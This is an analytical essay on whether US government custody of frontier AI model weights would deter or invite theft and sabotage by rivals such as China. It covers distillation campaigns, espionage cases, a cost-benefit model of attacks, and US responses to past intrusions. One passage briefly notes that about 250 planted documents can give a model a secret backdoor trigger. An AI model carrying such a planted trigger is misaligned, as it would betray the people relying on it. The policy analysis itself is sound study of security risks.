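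Lesser attacks might only cause delay, because developers can restore an earlier saved version of a damaged model and shut down machines before an attack spreads. According to the MIRI essay, players in tabletop exercises about superintelligence commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped either. A country that thinks its survival is at stake won't give up because of a delay. To deter it, a rival might have to threaten things unrelated to AI, which would be deterrence by punishment and carry a greater danger of war.

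Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. Sabotage would slow the rival's project and force its owners to spend money on protection. If the owners still refused to negotiate, everyone would know what they intended. Hendrycks and Khoja think that without agreed steps of escalation and some communication, frightened governments would attack each other's projects anyway, and more recklessly. They also reject the charge that threatening sabotage is aggressive, because they consider it self-defense against a country seeking total dominance.

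The RAND objection is strong while the American AI industry is spread across many companies and sites. It would be weaker if a national project gathered the best chips and researchers in one or two places, because China could do much more damage with a much smaller attack. So even someone who thinks MAIM is unrealistic has reason to worry about centralizing the work.

Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through cyberattacks, sabotage or force, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. He multiplies the three to get about 25%. A data center can be a target even if the United States doesn't back down, so the first two figures matter more here, and their product is 42%. These are one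 researcher's guesses, and they cover everything from hacking to nuclear weapons without distinguishing between government and private projects.

### What custody itself supplies

The most important premise is that AI would give a decisive advantage, and whether it would depends on the technology, not on state custody. The government also doesn't centralize anything just by keeping a copy of a finished model. If someone destroyed the Los Alamos computer that runs OpenAI's o3, OpenAI would still have the weights and could keep training better models elsewhere. Los Alamos may be a target because it designs nuclear weapons, but running o3 there adds very little to the reasons to attack it.

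State custody can give rivals evidence of American intentions. A model at a weapons laboratory is more obviously meant for national power than one that a company sells to millions of people for almost any use. But a rival can learn as much from how officials use a model. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) model what could happen once AI becomes an instrument of national power. They argue that rivals would then have a reason to degrade each other's chips, electricity, water and skilled workforce, and cite Iran's drone attacks on data centers as an example. They assume that AI becomes such an instrument rather than prove it, and their model doesn't require the state to hold the weights. The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos to look for weak points in Chinese infrastructure would fit that assumption just as well.

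Of the forms of state custody, a national project comes closest to giving rivals all the other reasons to attack. It would suggest an intention to dominate, put the work in fewer places, and perhaps prevent rivals from stealing the weights. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, judge the risk of war to be high under an American national project and medium if private companies continue with light regulation. Their national project also includes an attempt to control AI development worldwide, so the comparison can't show how much of the extra risk comes from custody itself.

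The United States could try to keep custody of the weights without making them a military target. Mazarr suggests that it formally promise not to attack China's AI projects, show restraint in using its own, and make those projects harder to destroy by hiding, dispersing and duplicating their parts. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race. Dispersal would reduce what an attacker gains from any single strike. But every site that runs a model needs a copy of its weights, so each new site gives thieves another place to steal them.

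## The case that capability draws attackers whoever holds the weights

A third view is that rivals care mostly about what a model can do, whereas the cases for deterrence and for danger both assume that rivals care who holds the weights. A government that wants a model for its hackers will try to take it from whichever company or agency guards it worst. One that fears American superintelligence will be just as afraid if a private firm builds it. State custody might then make the weights harder to steal without much affecting who wants them.

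### A year of interviews

Jeremie and Edouard Harris set out this view most fully in *America's Superintelligence Project*, written for the firm Gladstone AI in April 2025. They spent 12 months working out how the US government could run a project to build superintelligence, and interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals, former special forces operators and data center builders. In November 2024 they toured a data center that housed AI clusters for a large cloud company. They valued the facility at $2 billion. One former operator thought someone could destroy a key component there for less than $20,000, and the center's head of security guessed that repairs would take at least six months.

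They argue that companies claim to be building something close to a superweapon, and that hostile states will respond as the companies get near it. Rivals are therefore "just as likely" to sabotage American AI if private companies stay in charge as under a national project. Some of the security specialists they interviewed, including former National Security Agency officers, thought the current path would most likely lead to theft and sabotage. A hostile state would steal the weights as an American lab closed in on superintelligence, then damage its training hardware so the lab couldn't finish.

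Other parts of their report fit this view less well. They expect a national project to "invite" China to speed up its work and try to slow the American effort. They also warn that the project's data center would become a "magnet for sabotage" and perhaps for military attack, so they would build it far from towns. These warnings fit the claim about private companies if any data center that close to superintelligence would attract the same attacks. The Harrises also doubt that China could push much harder than it already does. If they are right, a national project would provoke little extra effort.

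The Harrises' demand for offensive counterintelligence is a bigger problem. The intelligence and special forces veterans they consulted insisted that ordinary security could never protect such a project. It would need a team that hunted for threats and disrupted rival AI projects from the first day, which a private company generally can't do legally. China would then have reason to attack the national project to stop the attacks on its own AI, a motive it doesn't have for attacking a private lab. The Harrises accept the risk of escalation, but think that building superintelligence would probably provoke retaliation eventually. Even if they are right, attacking China from the start could bring on that retaliation much sooner.

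Readers can check little of the evidence. Most of the interviewees are anonymous, and the Harrises blacked out many passages, sometimes whole paragraphs. They had good reasons, since nobody should publish instructions for wrecking a data center on a small budget. But their most serious claim about theft is also among the vaguest. Between 2022 and early 2024, lab insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. They don't identify the lab, the model or the country in any of these alleged thefts. The public cases they cite in support include phishing emails to OpenAI employees, a cryptographic key that Chinese hackers obtained from Microsoft, and trade secrets that an engineer took from Google, none of which was a theft of weights.

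### What made American models worth stealing

Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, is more cautious. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), his testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission on 30 April, he said that until recently China had only limited reasons to steal American AI. He said this was changing because the best models had begun to give their users a tactical advantage, especially in hacking. Anthropic had also withheld Mythos from the public, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. AI companies had become more tempting targets, too, because they had built up a backlog of thousands of newly discovered software flaws.

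The change Lohn describes came from the models' abilities and happened while private companies held the weights, which supports the view that capability matters more than custody. But his remark about Mythos also suggests that state custody could add to the motive for theft, because foreigners can't test a model that stays on a classified network. A company can add to that motive too by restricting access to its own model.

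Lohn also warns Americans not to assume that China shares their goals. He says American companies are racing to build the most capable AI, while China is trying to spread cheap models that are good enough for most purposes. China blocks American AI services. By late April it had bought none of the advanced chips that Washington had recently agreed to let it buy, even though smugglers had brought in billions of dollars' worth. Chinese officials may also worry about hidden behavior in a foreign model. Researchers have shown that 250 planted documents can be enough to give a model a secret trigger. Lohn therefore calls China's incentives to steal American AI "mixed", whereas the Harrises describe a country already doing nearly all it can to steal it.

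### What thieves have taken from companies

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied employees' discussions of the company's technology. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in 2024, reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and told neither the public nor the FBI. The breach is evidence that a private lab's secrets attract thieves, but it isn't evidence that a state was behind this theft.

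The case against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer charged with taking AI secrets, has produced much more evidence. Ding joined Google in 2019 and began copying files three years later, while a Chinese startup was trying to recruit him. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), he uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal account. The pages described the chips and software that Google's data centers use to train large models. Ding then founded a company in China and told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He also applied to a talent program run by the Shanghai government.

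In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out all the espionage counts because there was not enough evidence that Ding had intended or known that he would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding is appealing the remaining convictions.

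As far as anyone has proved, Ding was an entrepreneur stealing for his own business. He clearly hoped for official support, but it would be wrong to count him as a Chinese spy. He took neither a finished model nor its weights, so he could have copied the same files even if the government had held Google's weights under armed guard. The hacker who read OpenAI's messages could likewise have read them if the government had held OpenAI's weights. Custody of the weights also doesn't protect knowledge of training methods. Researchers told the Harrises that a single improvement in those methods could make a frontier model ten times cheaper to train, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes.

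The punishments in Ding's case were slow and fairly mild. He received a day less than a year in prison, as Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. In October 2026, nearly three years after he left Google, the State Department imposed sanctions on his company and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese investor in startups. The sanctions forbid Americans to buy significant amounts of these entities' shares or bonds. The government was willing to punish foreign companies for a theft from a private company, even though the stolen secrets were not in state custody.

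### Copying a model by using it

A rival can also copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. It becomes contentious when a competitor does it without permission, using false accounts to get around the owner's restrictions.

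Three American companies described distillation campaigns against their models in February 2026, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these and focused on coding and using software tools. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which it could then use to train its own model. Commercial middlemen supplied the accounts. One of them ran more than 20,000 at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests to disguise it. When Anthropic closed accounts, new ones appeared within hours.

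OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from its models and hidden their traffic behind other companies' services. Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models. According to Briefly's *Why AI Companies Are Suddenly Worried About Theft*, Google attributed them to researchers and "private sector entities all over the world" and did not accuse a state.

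These remain accusations based mainly on the companies' own records, though the US government has since backed them. In April 2026 the White House's science office found that organizations based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The office's memorandum doesn't establish that the Chinese government ordered the campaigns. Beijing may still benefit from them, since American officials have indicated that DeepSeek willingly helps China's military and intelligence services.

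It isn't clear that unauthorized distillation is illegal. Lohn told the commission that American laws on hacking, copyright and economic espionage might or might not cover it. Just Security notes that a model's answers may not qualify as trade secrets, and that nobody outside the companies can easily measure how much a copier gains. Distillation transfers only some of the abilities a thief would get by stealing the weights, so calling both "model theft" exaggerates what the Chinese companies probably got.

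The campaigns show strong demand for American capability while the models are in private hands. State custody would not directly affect the campaigns as long as the company kept selling access, because the copier needs only an account. Taking the model off the market would stop new copying through customer accounts, but it would also leave anyone who still wanted the model with fewer alternatives to stealing the weights.

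Even a restricted model can leak through its users. In April 2026 a handful of people from a private online forum got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reports that the group guessed the model's location from what an earlier leak had revealed about the company's habits. They used Mythos regularly, though reportedly not for hacking. There is no sign that they copied the weights or worked for a government.

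### The theft that nobody has confirmed

By December 2026 no frontier lab or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading model's weights, but a theft can go unnoticed or unreported. A former OpenAI researcher told the Harrises about two security flaws that together would have let someone reach the company's most valuable weights and copy them out. The researcher said that managers knew about the flaws and left them open for months, though nobody has shown that a thief used them.

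Some people in the labs have been too reassured by the lack of a confirmed theft. Edouard Harris told The Washington Times (2024) about a lab security official who wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's own. The Harrises found this baffling, since a state that had stolen a model would be unlikely to put it on a public leaderboard. It could give the model to its hackers and let Chinese companies keep releasing weaker ones.

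But the distillation campaigns are modest evidence against the claim that states regularly steal weights and share them with their companies. If DeepSeek and MiniMax had the best American models, they would have had little reason to collect answers through thousands of fake accounts. The Chinese government might have stolen weights and kept them from these companies, or the thefts might have stopped after 2024. Still, the Harrises advise Americans to assume that China passes the labs' algorithmic secrets to its leading AI companies, and the distillation suggests that those companies were short of help.

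### How hard a rival would try

The thefts from OpenAI and Google, together with the distillation, show that a model doesn't need to be in state custody to attract thieves. Soviet spies also stole from private contractors in the 1940s. But these cases can't show how the same thieves would treat a model held by a government. Companies hold nearly all the frontier weights, so nearly all the known attempts have been against companies.

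Someone can accept that capability starts the attacks and still argue that custody makes the attackers more determined. RAND's widely used security levels for AI, published in 2024, take into account how much effort a state puts into an attack. A lab at level four should withstand most standard operations by the world's best state hackers, while level five is for their "top-priority operations". The same hackers may carry out both, but they have more money and time for a top-priority operation and are more willing to take risks. A specialist told the Harrises that level four would take at least a year and a half to reach, and that level five would almost certainly require new buildings. If custody made a model a top-priority target before those buildings were ready, it could make a successful theft more likely.

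Moving one model onto a classified network shows a foreign intelligence service where to focus its limited staff, as would drawing a red line around named models. A company can give a similar hint by restricting a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The signal from custody would matter most for a model that rivals had underestimated, and least for one that already topped every public ranking.

Custody would probably also change the mix of attackers. An engineer who wants to launch a startup, or a company that wants cheap training data, is unlikely to try to break into a nuclear weapons laboratory. The remaining thieves would mostly be intelligence services, which are more patient and less afraid of prison. The government could then face fewer but more dangerous attempts to steal the weights.

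How much state custody could increase China's effort to steal weights depends on how hard China is already trying. If the Harrises are right that it can hardly do more, custody would make little difference. Lohn's evidence suggests that it could do more. China turns down American chips it could legally buy, and its companies still copy models through false accounts, so stealing weights doesn't seem to be its first priority, though custody could make it so.

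## How the claims fit into one attacker's calculation

Some of the disagreement about state custody comes from people discussing different parts of the same decision. A government considering stealing a model has to weigh whether the theft would succeed, what the weights are worth to it, and what would happen if it got caught. The case for deterrence is mostly about getting caught, while the case that custody is dangerous is mostly about how valuable or threatening the model looks. Both could be right, so the answer depends on which effect is larger.

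### When theft pays

A rival that weighs costs against benefits will steal the weights if

p × V > c + a × r × L

- p is the chance that the theft succeeds.
- V is the value of the weights to the rival.
- c is the cost of the operation.
- a is the chance that the victim attributes the theft to the rival.
- r is the chance that the victim retaliates once it has done so.
- L is the loss that retaliation would inflict.

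The left side is the expected gain and the right side is the expected loss. All six numbers are the rival's estimates, so r stays low if nobody in Beijing believes an American president would retaliate, even if the president is privately determined to.

Better protection lowers p and usually raises c. The argument that robbing a state is riskier than robbing a company concerns r and L. The tripwire argument concerns r specifically, because its premise is that a government would find the theft hard to ignore. People who think custody signals that the weights are a strategic weapon expect it to raise V, while those who think rivals care only about capability expect V to stay the same whoever holds the weights.

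Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.5, V is 100, c is 5, a is 0.8, r is 0.2 and L is 50. The expected gain from theft is 50 and the expected cost is 5 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 50, or 13, so theft is well worth attempting. If the government takes custody and the rival then thinks retaliation is three times as likely, r rises to 0.6 and the expected cost rises to 29, which is still less than the gain. Even if retaliation were certain after attribution, the expected cost would be only 45.

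If custody also cuts the chance of success to 0.2, the gain falls to 20 and theft is no longer worthwhile. Without the threat of punishment, the better protection would not be enough, because a gain of 20 still exceeds the original cost of 13. But if custody also convinces the rival that the weights are worth more than 145, theft becomes worthwhile again. These numbers are only illustrative, and with others, protection or punishment alone might be enough.

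### What the formula leaves out

The terms aren't independent. A government that threatens a very large L may be less likely to carry out the threat, which would lower r. The quality of the evidence affects r too. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who wants to punish only the guilty but has unreliable evidence about which of several possible attackers is responsible. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, it draws more of the suspicion, and the others can attack more safely. Russia might steal a model more readily if it expected Americans to blame China.

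NSI's slides on the same model (2019) recommend aggressive retaliation when the culprit is clear and restraint otherwise, and warn that better attribution technology will not always improve deterrence. The US government usually works out who was behind a major cyber operation but struggles to prove it in public, which leaves the culprit room to deny it, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from RAND, the security company Irregular and others. So a may already be fairly high for a large theft, and r is probably the weaker of the two.

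V varies a great deal between thieves. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a country short of chips, such as Russia, couldn't make money by selling access to a stolen model, except perhaps one that wasn't already available to the public. That exception matters for state custody because a government is likely to want exactly the models that companies hold back.

The formula also assumes that the weights are in one place. If the company keeps its own copy, custody in the example would deter theft only if the same protection and the same threat also covered the company's servers.

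### When sabotage pays

The condition for sabotage has the same form:

p × H > c + a × r × L

H is the harm the rival expects to avoid by stopping the project, and the other terms now describe sabotage instead of theft. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the standoff described in *Superintelligence Strategy*, depends on H being very large.

H depends on what the AI could do and on what the rival thinks the leading country would do with its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats this as a game between two states. State A is on its way to a decisive strategic advantage, and State B can attack before A gets there. If B doesn't attack, A later chooses whether to use its advantage against B's sovereignty. The paper adapts earlier models in which a defender tries to show that it will fight if challenged. Here A tries to show that it would not use its advantage against B, because B may attack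 if it doubts this.

Suppose B would lose 200 if A exploited the advantage, and B puts the chance of that at 40%, so H is 80. If a government takeover of the leading lab persuades B that the chance is 60%, H rises to 120, although the technology is the same. A takeover that was clearly meant mainly for safety might raise H less, or lower it.

Most of the time H is probably too small to justify open force. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines three scenarios and judges the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. It finds that war is most likely if leaders expect the first country with AGI to gain a decisive and lasting advantage. It also finds that a country is relatively more likely to attack preventively to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The country with the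 best AI might therefore be the more likely attacker, which weakens the argument that American custody would provoke a Chinese missile strike. But the paper is about military action, and covert sabotage needs a much smaller H because the saboteur may never be identified.

### How custody could deter theft and invite sabotage

Better security for the weights makes losing the race to AGI worse, because the loser can't easily steal the winner's model. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that this gives each side more reason to race. It may also give the side that is behind more reason to attack, as Katzke and Futerman argue.

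Extending the earlier example shows this. Suppose that China expects to lose 160 if only the United States has the model, and that a stolen copy would halve this loss. The 80 saved is most of the 100 that the weights are worth to China. Suppose also that sabotage has a 0.3 chance of working and costs 10 to attempt, and that a = 0.5, r = 0.6 and L = 100. The expected cost of sabotage is then 40.

Before custody, China steals. Theft has an even chance of halving China's loss, so it lowers the expected loss from 160 to 120. Sabotaging the project as well would avoid 36 of that at a cost of 40, so China only steals. After custody, theft is no longer worthwhile and China faces the full loss of 160. Sabotage would now avoid 48, still at a cost of 40, so China switches from theft to sabotage even if its view of the model and of American intentions hasn't changed.

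The United States could prevent this by extending its threat to sabotage. If China thought the chance of retaliation for sabotage was 0.8 instead of 0.6, its expected loss would be 50 and sabotage would not be worthwhile either. Guards and isolated networks would also make sabotage less likely to work. The switch from theft to sabotage is mainly a danger with a national project, where the weights and the work on new models are in the same place.

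### Forethought's analysis and its critics

The closest published analysis of these opposing effects is Davidson and Hadshar's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which Forethought, their research group, calls a rough note. It examines centralization, which they define as merging all the AGI projects or shutting down all but the leading one. They think this might amount to nationalization, but a milder arrangement seems more likely to them. The analysis therefore fits a national project much better than a copy of model weights at Los Alamos.

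Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from, other things being equal, because it would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them, and access to the government's best protection. But it might also provoke more serious attacks, and provoke them earlier, before the defenses were ready. The government could instead provide or require strong security at several companies. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the weights would be harder to steal but attackers would have a stronger motive to steal them, so the net effect is unclear.

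They are more confident about which thieves better security would stop. It shuts out weaker ones, but China is among the most capable and would have the strongest motive. A single project is therefore more likely to keep dangerous models from spreading widely than to keep them from China. In the formula, p falls a lot for a criminal gang but much less for Chinese intelligence, whose V may also rise.

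Readers of the note disputed the claim about motive. One argued that it confused centralization with capability. A central project might have more resources and therefore better models, which are more tempting to steal, but if its models were only as capable as those of separate projects, the incentive to steal them should be the same and their security better. One of the note's two writers conceded some confusion but thought the motive would still be stronger, because putting everything into one project would give China more reason to believe that AGI mattered most and that the United States was out to dominate.

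The critic found this plausible but doubted that it was an "incentive" in the sense of rational self-interest, because China would be reacting to America's opinion of AI, or competing for the sake of it, rather than responding to what the AI could do. The word was changed to "motivation", which may have conceded too much. If Chinese officials think Washington knows more than they do about what its models can do, they can rationally treat Washington's behavior as evidence and raise their estimate of V. The effect should be weak if they already understand the models well.

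The note says that a single project, if it were big enough, could have a larger attack surface, meaning more places where an intruder could get in. A reader objected that one project should be easier to defend than three with the same total resources, since there would be only one set of software to check. The reply was that the resources wouldn't stay the same. Three labs with 100 employees each have 300 people whom a spy could recruit, but a government determined to beat China might build a project with 1,000.

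Another critic thought that several projects would be only as secure as the weakest one, and that more projects would mean more people who could leak. The reply was that each project only needs to be secure enough, and that the government could probably bring two to five projects up to RAND's level four, and maybe level five. If so, much of the protection people hope to get from custody is available without it. But that estimate was a guess in a comment thread, and level five may need new buildings at every site.

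### Hiding custody or announcing it

Custody can make a thief fear punishment only if the thief knows about it. If the government holds the weights in secret, a rival who finds them has no reason to expect a stronger response than usual. In the first example, r stays at 0.2, so the theft is still worthwhile even if p falls to 0.2. But a government that announces it holds the weights and will punish theft can't also hide them or conceal how much it values them.

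Gekker and colleagues want the United States to develop a national strategy for deterring attacks on its AI, because it has never said how it would respond to the theft of weights, and private ownership makes its position even more ambiguous. But they warn that officially calling AI systems strategic could encourage an attack by revealing their value and vulnerability. In the example, an announcement that triples r is worth making as long as it raises V by less than 45%.

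A partial way out is to keep the detailed strategy mostly classified and publish a short statement that is deliberately less specific, as Gekker and colleagues suggest. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) provides some support for this. In its model, a defender who can't reliably identify attackers can still sometimes deter them with noisy signals about its power to retaliate. A government could likewise threaten anyone who steals a frontier model, without saying which models it holds or where, though attackers could more easily dismiss such a broad threat as a bluff.

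Secrecy may not last, as the leak about the National Security Agency's use of Mythos illustrates. Whether or not the agency had custody of the model, such a leak is the worst outcome for deterrence, because rivals learn that the state values the model but hear no threat meant to protect it.

### What the disagreement turns on

Nobody can measure these terms directly, but there is evidence about most of them. The evidence about r and L includes how the United States has punished past intrusions, especially whether it reacted more strongly when the victim was a government agency than when it was a company. What foreign spies have sought, and from whom, is evidence about whether V depends on who holds a secret. The history of attacks on other weapons programs gives some idea of how threatening a project has to look, and how close to completion it has to be, before a rival strikes.

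The case against custody also assumes that private ownership gives a data center some protection that it would lose under the state. Whether it does depends on the law of war and on whether armies follow it. Custody can raise V or H only if China learns something new from it. If Chinese officials already regard the American labs as part of the American state, moving the weights onto a government server may hardly change their estimates.

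## How the United States has answered intrusions into agencies and into companies

Fear of punishment makes weights safer in state custody only if foreign spies expect a harsher response to a break-in at an agency than to one at a company. American officials have often suggested the opposite. They have described spying on governments as something all states do, including their own, and have been angriest about spies who steal from companies to help those companies' competitors. If the United States follows that distinction in practice, state custody might lead it to treat theft of the weights as ordinary spying rather than punish it.

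### Clapper and Hayden on the personnel files

In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal government's civilian staff, announced that hackers had taken its records. Its director told a Senate committee that one breach had exposed data on 4.2 million current and former employees, according to NDTV's *US Intelligence Chief Says China Top Suspect in Government Hacks*. Another breach reached the security-clearance files, and the two breaches together affected about 22 million people. Clearance forms ask about relatives abroad, debts and drug use, so a foreign intelligence service could use the answers to find Americans to recruit or blackmail.

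Three weeks later James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, called China the "leading suspect" in the OPM breach. Federal News Network's *U.S. intelligence chief calls China 'leading suspect' in OPM breach* quotes him as saying "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did". He added that American agencies wouldn't have hesitated if they'd had the same chance. Michael Hayden, who had run both the NSA and the CIA, was blunter and called the records a legitimate target for foreign intelligence (quoted in Wittes 2015, *Michael Hayden*). He said that he wouldn't have asked permission before taking the equivalent Chinese records, and that the episode was "not shame on China".

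Clapper said such thefts would continue until they carried some kind of penalty, but that worries about unintended consequences had made it hard to create one. Neither the White House nor Admiral Mike Rogers, then head of the NSA, would name a suspect. Rogers said that naming a country involved policy decisions outside his job. He was fairly confident that American agencies could find out who was behind an attack, so the government may have known who was responsible.

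Beijing could easily answer any complaint by accusing the United States of hacking China. In WGBH's *In Data Breach, Reluctance to Point the Finger at China* (2015), a Chinese official says hackers had broken into 80% of the Chinese government's websites and that most of the attacks came from the United States.

### The 2015 agreement

President Obama stated the distinction most clearly that September, in the White House's *Remarks by the President to the Business Roundtable* (2015). He told chief executives that the United States would do everything it could to keep China from getting state secrets, but understood that China would try. He called stealing trade secrets from companies "fundamentally different" and an act of aggression. He said his administration was preparing measures that would put significant strain on relations if China didn't stop.

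Nine days later, Obama and President Xi Jinping reached an agreement. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, Rennack and Theohary's summary for Congress, lists a commitment to refrain from cyber theft of intellectual property. The full text in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015) is narrower, covering only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The two governments also set up a regular ministerial dialogue and a hotline. The text contains no penalty for breaking the promise, and neither side promised to stop spying on the other's government.

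Lohn remembers that Americans in that period were optimistic that China would limit its hacking to targets they considered legitimate. It wasn't clear whether those included the personnel files, the credit bureau Equifax, or the infrastructure that a Chinese campaign called Volt Typhoon later entered. By April 2026 he heard much less optimism, and thought the Chinese leadership saw hacking as one of many ways to acquire American technology.

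### Nine intrusions compared

The times in the table run from public disclosure of the intrusion to when an American official first blamed a country, except for the 2014 indictment, where they run from the thefts.

| Target | Attacker | What they took or damaged | Time to attribution | Public response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agency:** Office of Personnel Management (2015) | China, as "leading suspect" | Personnel and clearance files on about 22 million people | Three weeks | No sanctions or charges announced for the breach |
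| **Agency:** nine agencies, through SolarWinds (2020) | Russia's foreign intelligence service | Access to agency networks, and potentially to more than 16,000 systems worldwide | Three weeks for "likely" Russian; four months for formal naming | Sanctions and ten expulsions, in a package that also covered election interference |
| **Agency:** State and Commerce email (2023) | Hackers linked to China | Unclassified email, including the commerce secretary's | Under two weeks | Complaints to Beijing; no sanctions announced |
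| **Agency:** Treasury (2024) | Hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security | Access to workstations and unclassified documents | Same day | Sanctions within three weeks; charges and more sanctions in March 2025 |
| **Company:** five manufacturers and a union (2014 indictment) | Chinese army officers | Designs, cost data, passwords and email | Two to six years | Criminal charges against five officers |
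| **Company:** Sony Pictures (2014) | North Korea | Email and films; thousands of computers wiped | Under four weeks | Sanctions within six weeks; charges in 2018 |
| **Company:** Equifax (2017) | Chinese army officers | Personal data on about half of all Americans | Nearly two and a half years | Criminal charges against four officers |
| **Company:** users of Microsoft Exchange (2021) | Hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security | Email from tens of thousands of organizations | Four and a half months | Joint condemnation with allies; an arrest in Italy in 2025 |
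| **Company:** telecommunications firms, by Salt Typhoon (2024) | Hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security | Officials' calls and data; systems for wiretap requests | About a month | Sanctions on one company; reported plans for more, then a halt |

All five intrusions into companies eventually led to sanctions or criminal charges, compared with two of the four into agencies. That fits the pattern, but nine famous cases are far too few to measure anything, and several don't fit clearly into either group.

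The 2014 indictment describes the clearest case of commercial theft. The Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* describes officers who took pipe designs from Westinghouse while it was building four nuclear power plants in China and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company. They also took cost data and legal correspondence from the solar panel maker SolarWorld at about the time of its trade dispute with Chinese competitors. One officer had built a "secret" database about the steel industry for a state-owned company. These were the first American charges against known state actors for hacking, and Attorney General Eric Holder said companies should succeed by innovating, not because their government could steal for them. But China was never likely to hand over its officers for trial.

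North Korea's hackers destroyed Sony's data and threatened cinemas to stop the release of a comedy about killing the country's leader. Washington was punishing coercion and damage more than any spying, and would presumably have done the same if the hackers had wiped an agency's computers instead of a company's.

In both the Equifax breach and the theft of the personnel files, Chinese hackers took personal data on enormous numbers of Americans, which could help an intelligence service identify and recruit people. In 2020 Attorney General William Barr said that the United States doesn't normally charge foreign soldiers and spies, but he made an exception for the indiscriminate theft of civilians' data. The United States made no such exception for the hackers who took the personnel files. It looks as if the government treated theft from a company more severely than theft from the state, even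 though the data was similar. But the decisions came under different presidents, and Washington was much more hostile to Beijing in 2020 than in 2015.

The 2023 theft of email from the State and Commerce departments, eight years after Clapper's remark, drew much the same reaction. Rob Joyce, then the NSA's director of cybersecurity, described it as Chinese espionage of the sort that nation-states do, which the United States had to defend against and push back on.

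### Two victims and one announcement

On 17 January 2025, the Biden administration punished hackers who had broken into an agency and hackers who had broken into companies. Both groups were Chinese, had links to the Ministry of State Security, and had been spying, which makes this the closest thing to a controlled comparison.

The Treasury disclosed in December that hackers had got into an unknown number of its workstations, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury levels sanctions tied to a massive hack of telecom companies*. A group known as Salt Typhoon hacked at least nine telecommunications firms. The group intercepted officials' communications and entered the systems that phone companies use to handle wiretap requests, according to Nextgov's *US sanctions Chinese firm behind sweeping Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *US Sanctions Chinese Entities for Telecoms,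 Treasury Hacks* (2025) adds that the group collected audio and data from senior figures, including Donald Trump, then president-elect.

The United States imposed nearly the same penalties for breaching an agency as for breaching companies. In 2025, the Treasury Department sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a hacker in Shanghai, for the breach of its own network, and a company in Sichuan for the telecommunications breaches (*Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon*). The sanctions froze anything they owned in the United States and generally barred Americans from doing business with them. The deputy secretary promised to pursue hackers who attack Americans, their companies and their government, and specifically mentioned those who had targeted the Treasury.

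The Treasury break-in later drew the stronger response. In March 2025, under President Trump, the Justice Department announced charges against 12 Chinese contract hackers and police officers, including Yin. The Treasury Department also sanctioned a company that had employed Yin and its majority owner, Zhou Shuai. This is modest evidence in favor of state custody, because the government pursued the hackers who broke into its own agency somewhat further than it pursued Salt Typhoon. But the extra punishment fell on contractors, and there is no sign that it did the Chinese government much harm.

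### Salt Typhoon and the trade truce

By late 2025 the administration was reportedly considering much more serious sanctions over Salt Typhoon, this time on the Ministry of State Security itself. In December the Financial Times reported that the administration had halted those plans to protect that autumn's trade truce and would not impose major new export controls on China either, according to NDTV's *US Halted Plans To Sanction Chinese Spy Agency To Maintain Trade Truce* (2025). The Treasury declined to comment, so the account rests on the newspaper's sources, but it is consistent with the administration's public actions. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) noted that the administration had not yet responded publicly to Salt Typhoon at all, and judged that it cared less about punishing cyber spies than about managing trade with Beijing.

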